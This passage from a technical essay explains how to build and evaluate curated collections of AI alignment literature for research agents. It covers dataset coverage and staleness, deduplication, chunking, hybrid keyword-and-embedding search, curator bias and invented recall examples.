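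The dataset's age is a bigger problem. An undated page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, lists the last update as 16 November 2023. Someone working on the scraper wrote in 2026 that the hosted copy was out of date and that the code was the better starting point. The hosted copy could include the 2021 Forum review of goal-directedness, but Xu and Rivera's October 2024 preprint and Carlsmith's April 2025 essay are too recent. Developers should therefore check the latest changes in the GitHub repository and run the scraper themselves, because changes to the code don't update the hosted files.

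### Newer collections

The 2026 database for which Claude read thousands of AI safety papers is much more recent. It holds nearly 4,000 papers, but its compiler found them through citations and warned that this would miss blog posts. After a reader suggested Distill and Transformer Circuits as sources, the compiler found that the database also had nothing from Distill and lacked two Transformer Circuits papers. The older dataset includes full scrapes of both sites.

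The compiler has since begun adding posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs, building on the Alignment Research Dataset's code. If this succeeds, the database would combine its recent papers with the older dataset's range of sources. Until then, developers can't assume that it covers posts.

*The Guardrail* is a website that collects new AI safety papers from arXiv every day. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges whether each paper is relevant and sorts it into one of ten categories. The site could help an agent find new preprints, but its announcement doesn't mention forums or blogs. One category is position papers, but the site will miss many essays because arXiv's computer-science section now accepts position papers only after peer review.

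Two collections cover LessWrong much more fully. *lesswrong 260509*, whose name suggests a date of 9 May 2026, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. It records which comment each reply answers, so an agent can follow an objection and the author's response. It covers all of the site's topics, not just alignment, but leaves out shortform posts, LessWrong's format for brief notes.

*I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a collection of 36,220 posts, 6,329 shortform posts and 289,721 comments from LessWrong, all with a score of at least 5, and 40,289 posts from 173 Substack publications. Its LessWrong portion has 21% fewer posts and 68% fewer comments than *lesswrong 260509*. Some of the difference must come from the dates and rules of the two crawls, but a minimum score seems to exclude a much larger share of comments than of posts. This matters for finding criticism,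 because a correct technical objection deep in a thread may get only one or two votes.

*Show LW* introduces Scry, a search tool that covers LessWrong, arXiv, Hacker News and other sites. An agent can query it in SQL and could, for example, list every LessWrong post before 2022 that mentions goal-directedness, in date order. This would help show who had an idea first. The developer says that Scry adds thousands of documents a day and can email users when the results of a saved query change.

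A developer may not need a stored collection for every site. LessWrong lets agents search the site as well as read posts and comments, and can return up to 100 items in a list. *EA Forum MCP Server* describes a similar tool for the EA Forum, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. These tools should be more up to date than a stored copy, but each covers a single site, so an agent would have to search them separately.

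### Preparing the documents

A developer who wants to connect the output of the Alignment Research Dataset's scraper to an agent first needs to clean it. Documents with very little text may be JavaScript notices rather than posts, and formulas may have lost their symbols, as in the GreaterWrong copy of the Goodhart post. For LessWrong posts, the developer can replace damaged text with the site's full Markdown version. A few dozen cleaned documents from each source are worth comparing with the originals, because a scraping error usually affects every page from that site.

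The whole-site scrapes also bring in unrelated material, since some sites, such as Gwern Branwen's, cover many subjects besides alignment. Marking such pages as off-topic is safer than deleting them, because a classifier can make mistakes and nobody would notice a page deleted in error.

The developer then merges the crossposted copies of each text into one record. LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies are easy to match because their addresses usually share an identifier. In each merged record, the developer marks one address as canonical, which is the one the agent should cite. The address where the author first published the text is a sensible choice.

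Next, the developer splits long documents into short passages for searching. The LessWrong search engine uses passages of about 360 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 270 words, so a 5,000-word essay becomes about 20 passages. The search engine's developer takes headings into account when splitting and keeps short pieces whole.

Each passage needs the post's title, author, date, source type and canonical URL, and the heading it came from. Without them, an agent could find a good definition and not know whose it was. The agent should also open the whole post before citing a passage. Garrabrant says "I propose" when he introduces his four mechanisms, but a later passage might contain only a mechanism's definition, which would read like an established result.

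### Searching by words and by meaning

A keyword search looks for the words in the query. It works well for names and unusual terms such as "regressional Goodhart", but it can miss a post that expresses the same idea in other words. An embedding search handles that case better. A model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and turns the query q into another. The tool then ranks each passage d by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

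similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. A query about "how researchers define whether an AI system pursues goals" could find the 2021 Forum review this way even if the query and the review shared few words.

The LessWrong search engine averages the vectors of a post's passages into one vector. This suits its public version, which takes the address of a post and returns the 100 most similar documents, but it would work less well for an agent with a specific question. Suppose one of a post's ten passages matches the query exactly and the vectors of the other nine all point in the same direction, at right angles to the query. The matching passage has a similarity of 1, but the average vector has a similarity of only 0.11. A post that is vaguely related throughout, with a similarity of 0.7,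 would rank far above it. An agent's tool should therefore store a separate vector for each passage.

Developers can run both kinds of search and combine the two rankings. One common formula adds up a score for each document:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

If the 2021 review came second in the keyword search and fifth in the embedding search, it would score 1/62 + 1/65, or 0.032. A document that came first in the embedding search but did not appear in the keyword search would score 1/61, or 0.016, so the review would rank higher. The formula uses only positions in the lists, so the developer doesn't have to convert the two searches' scores to the same scale.

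### Running the collection beside web search

The agent still needs web search for recent work and for anything the curators left out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an agent begins each round of work by reading the survey that the librarian agents compiled. It then runs a new web search, which can turn up methods the librarians missed, before ranking a few methods to try.

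An agent that always searches the collection first may pick up the forums' vocabulary and use it in its web searches. Those searches could then miss work by researchers in other fields who describe the same problem differently. A simple precaution is to have the agent write its first web queries before it sees any results from the collection.

The developer should also reserve places for each tool's results, such as five from the collection and five from the web, so that a long list from one doesn't crowd out the other. The developer also has to merge copies again at this point. If the collection returns the stored text of a post and the web returns its LessWrong page, the repetition could give the post extra weight, as it did in Schuster and colleagues' tests.

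The tool can supply each source's author, title, date and canonical address, and ordinary software can insert them into the report, so the agent only has to cite the right record. If the record is correct, this should prevent invented addresses and many wrong authors and dates. The agent could still present a conjecture as a finding or credit a later paper with a post's idea.

### The invented example with a collection

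Suppose the collection supplies all 12 forum posts that the agent lost for technical reasons. It already opened 12, so 24 of the 25 posts are now returned and opened. The exception is the post it passed over before. If the agent selects and cites posts at the same rates as in the original four-stage example, the results change as follows:

| Stage | Web search only | Collection added | Rate at this stage with the collection |
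|---|---|---|---|
| Returned and opened | 12 | 24 | 96% |
| Selected | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Cited correctly | 4 | 8 | 67% |

With the collection, recall for forum posts doubles from 16% to 32%, but this is still about half of the 60% for preprints. Making the collection more complete would hardly help. Even if the agent opened all 25 posts, recall would reach only 33%, because the agent would still leave out half of them and miscite a third of the rest.

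Improving the later stages could now raise recall much more. If the agent selected opened posts as often as it selects opened preprints, recall would rise from 32% to about 47%. If it instead made citation errors with posts only as often as with preprints, recall would be 45%. With both changes, recall would be about 65%.

However, the later rates may change. The newly found posts could be less relevant than those the agent found without help, which would justifiably lower the selection rate. More reading could also lead to more mistakes, since Onweller and colleagues found that accuracy fell as agents made more searches. But reliable author and date fields should reduce miscitation. If the collection contains preprints, it could also raise their recall, to at most 68% at the later rates in this example, which would widen the gap between the two source types again.

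One question isn't enough to show that the collection helped. Even if the agent kept its four correct citations and gained four more, an exact test of the paired results would give a p-value of 0.125, meaning that four changes would all go in the same direction about one time in eight if the collection had no effect.

No published study appears to have measured how well an agent finds and cites alignment posts before and after gaining access to a curated collection. The developer of the LessWrong search engine calls the prototype "pretty useful to me", which is encouraging but only one person's impression. The doubling in this example follows from the assumed rates, and the real improvement could be much smaller.

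### What a collection can make worse

An outdated collection would bias the agent's answers towards older work. Suppose eight of the 25 forum posts, and the same proportion of the 12 recoverable ones, appeared after the hosted dataset's last update in November 2023. The collection would then supply about eight posts instead of 12. The agent would open 20 posts, use ten and cite six or seven correctly, for a recall of about 27%. It might also describe a debate as unresolved when later posts had settled it. Showing the agent the date of the last update would help, because it could then search the web for newer work.

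A curated collection also reflects its curators' view of the field. The Alignment Research Dataset's maintainers warn that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. They address the warning to people who train models on the data, but an agent writing a report could also mistake a view that is common in the collection for one that is common among AI researchers.

Another example is the list of websites that the maintainers scrape in full, which includes MIRI's site and the personal site of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, but not Carlsmith's site, Redwood Research's blog or Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Some posts from those last three may still be in the dataset as crossposts or individual documents. But a post could be missing because nobody crossposted it, regardless of its quality.

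Critics from outside the field are especially easy to miss. *Researching Alignment Research* used a classifier trained to recognise papers similar to known alignment articles. If a legal scholar or an AI ethics researcher criticised the same ideas in different language, their paper could score below the cutoff. Citation searches can miss critics who don't cite the seed papers, and vote thresholds can remove comments the community dislikes. An agent that searched only such a collection could find plenty of disagreement between alignment researchers but no one who rejects their shared assumptions.

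Developers can ask a few such critics to nominate works for the collection. They can also tell the agent to search the web for objections to each main claim, using queries without alignment jargon. Neither step guarantees a balanced report, but both reach people whom the original selection methods tend to exclude.

The Alignment Research Dataset also includes secondary sources, such as newsletters, recommended course readings and AISafety.info's own answers to common questions. These are often clearer and shorter than the original works, so they may match a query better. An agent could easily cite a newsletter's summary of the Goodhart taxonomy instead of Garrabrant's post. Marking summaries as a separate kind of document and linking them to the works they describe would make the originals easier to find.

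The agent may also cite the collection too much because it is convenient to use, with pages that always load and tidy records. It would then favour posts for a reason unrelated to their quality, just as it would if it preferred sources with arXiv addresses. Anthropic's advice that agents should prefer specialised tools to generic ones could add to this problem, as could a tool name such as "trusted alignment sources". A neutral name such as "document search" is less likely to influence the agent.

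### Web search, the collection and both

An evaluator can find out what a collection contributes by giving the same agent the same questions with web search only, with the collection only, and with both. Running each setup with source labels shown and hidden gives six conditions. To hide the labels, the evaluator removes site names and replaces each web address with a neutral code, then converts the codes back after the agent has finished. Authors, titles and dates stay visible so the agent can still cite the work properly.

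The evaluator must compile the reference list independently of the collection, and can then mark which works the collection holds. If the list came from the collection, the collection would contain every work on it, and adding the collection would look more useful than it is.

The total number of searches, results and page visits should be the same in all six conditions. Otherwise the agent with both tools might do better just because it searched more. The runs should also take place within a few days of one another, since web results change.

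The invented example can show how to read the results. Suppose the collection holds 22 of the 25 forum posts and 15 of the 25 preprints. With both tools the agent opens 24 posts, as before, and the collection adds no preprints that web search had missed. Suppose also that hiding the labels raises the selection rate for opened posts from 50% to 62% and changes nothing else. Recall would then be:

| Search tools | Forum posts, labels shown | Forum posts, labels hidden | Preprints, either version |
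|---|---|---|---|
| Web only | 16% | 20% | 60% |
| Collection only | 29% | 36% | 41% |
| Both | 32% | 40% | 60% |

Used alone, the collection nearly doubles recall for posts but lowers recall for preprints by 19 points, so replacing web search with it would be a mistake. Hiding the labels adds 4 points with web search and 8 points with both tools. The effect is larger with both tools because the agent has twice as many posts to choose from. An evaluator who tested labels only with web search would therefore underestimate their effect on an agent that can find the posts.

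Even in the best condition, recall for posts is 20 points lower than for preprints. Better search and hidden labels can't close the remaining gap, because the agent still selects a smaller share of the posts it opens than of the preprints, and miscites more of those it selects. The evaluator would need the specialists' judgments to decide how many of the unused posts should have been included.

The same runs can reveal over-citation of the collection. In this example, the collection lacks 13 works on the reference list (three posts and ten preprints). If the agent correctly cites seven of these with web search only, but just three after it gains access to the collection, the new tool has probably drawn the agent away from the rest of the web. Total recall could hide this loss, because the agent might gain more works from the collection than it lost elsewhere.

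The comparison needs many questions. Suppose adding the collection raises recall for posts by an average of 16 points, with a standard deviation of 25 points across questions. With ten questions, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 34 points. With 20, it would run from 4 to 28, enough to conclude that the collection helps. The 8-point effect of hiding labels is harder to detect. If it varied as much between questions, the interval would run from −4 to 20 points with 20 questions and from about 2 to 14 with 60.

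With three runs per condition, 60 questions would take 1,080 runs. An evaluator who can't do that many could first compare web search alone with both tools together on 20 questions, with labels shown, which takes 120 runs. That would be enough to decide whether to keep the collection, and the evaluator could use the logs to find the stage where the most posts are lost after the agent starts using it.
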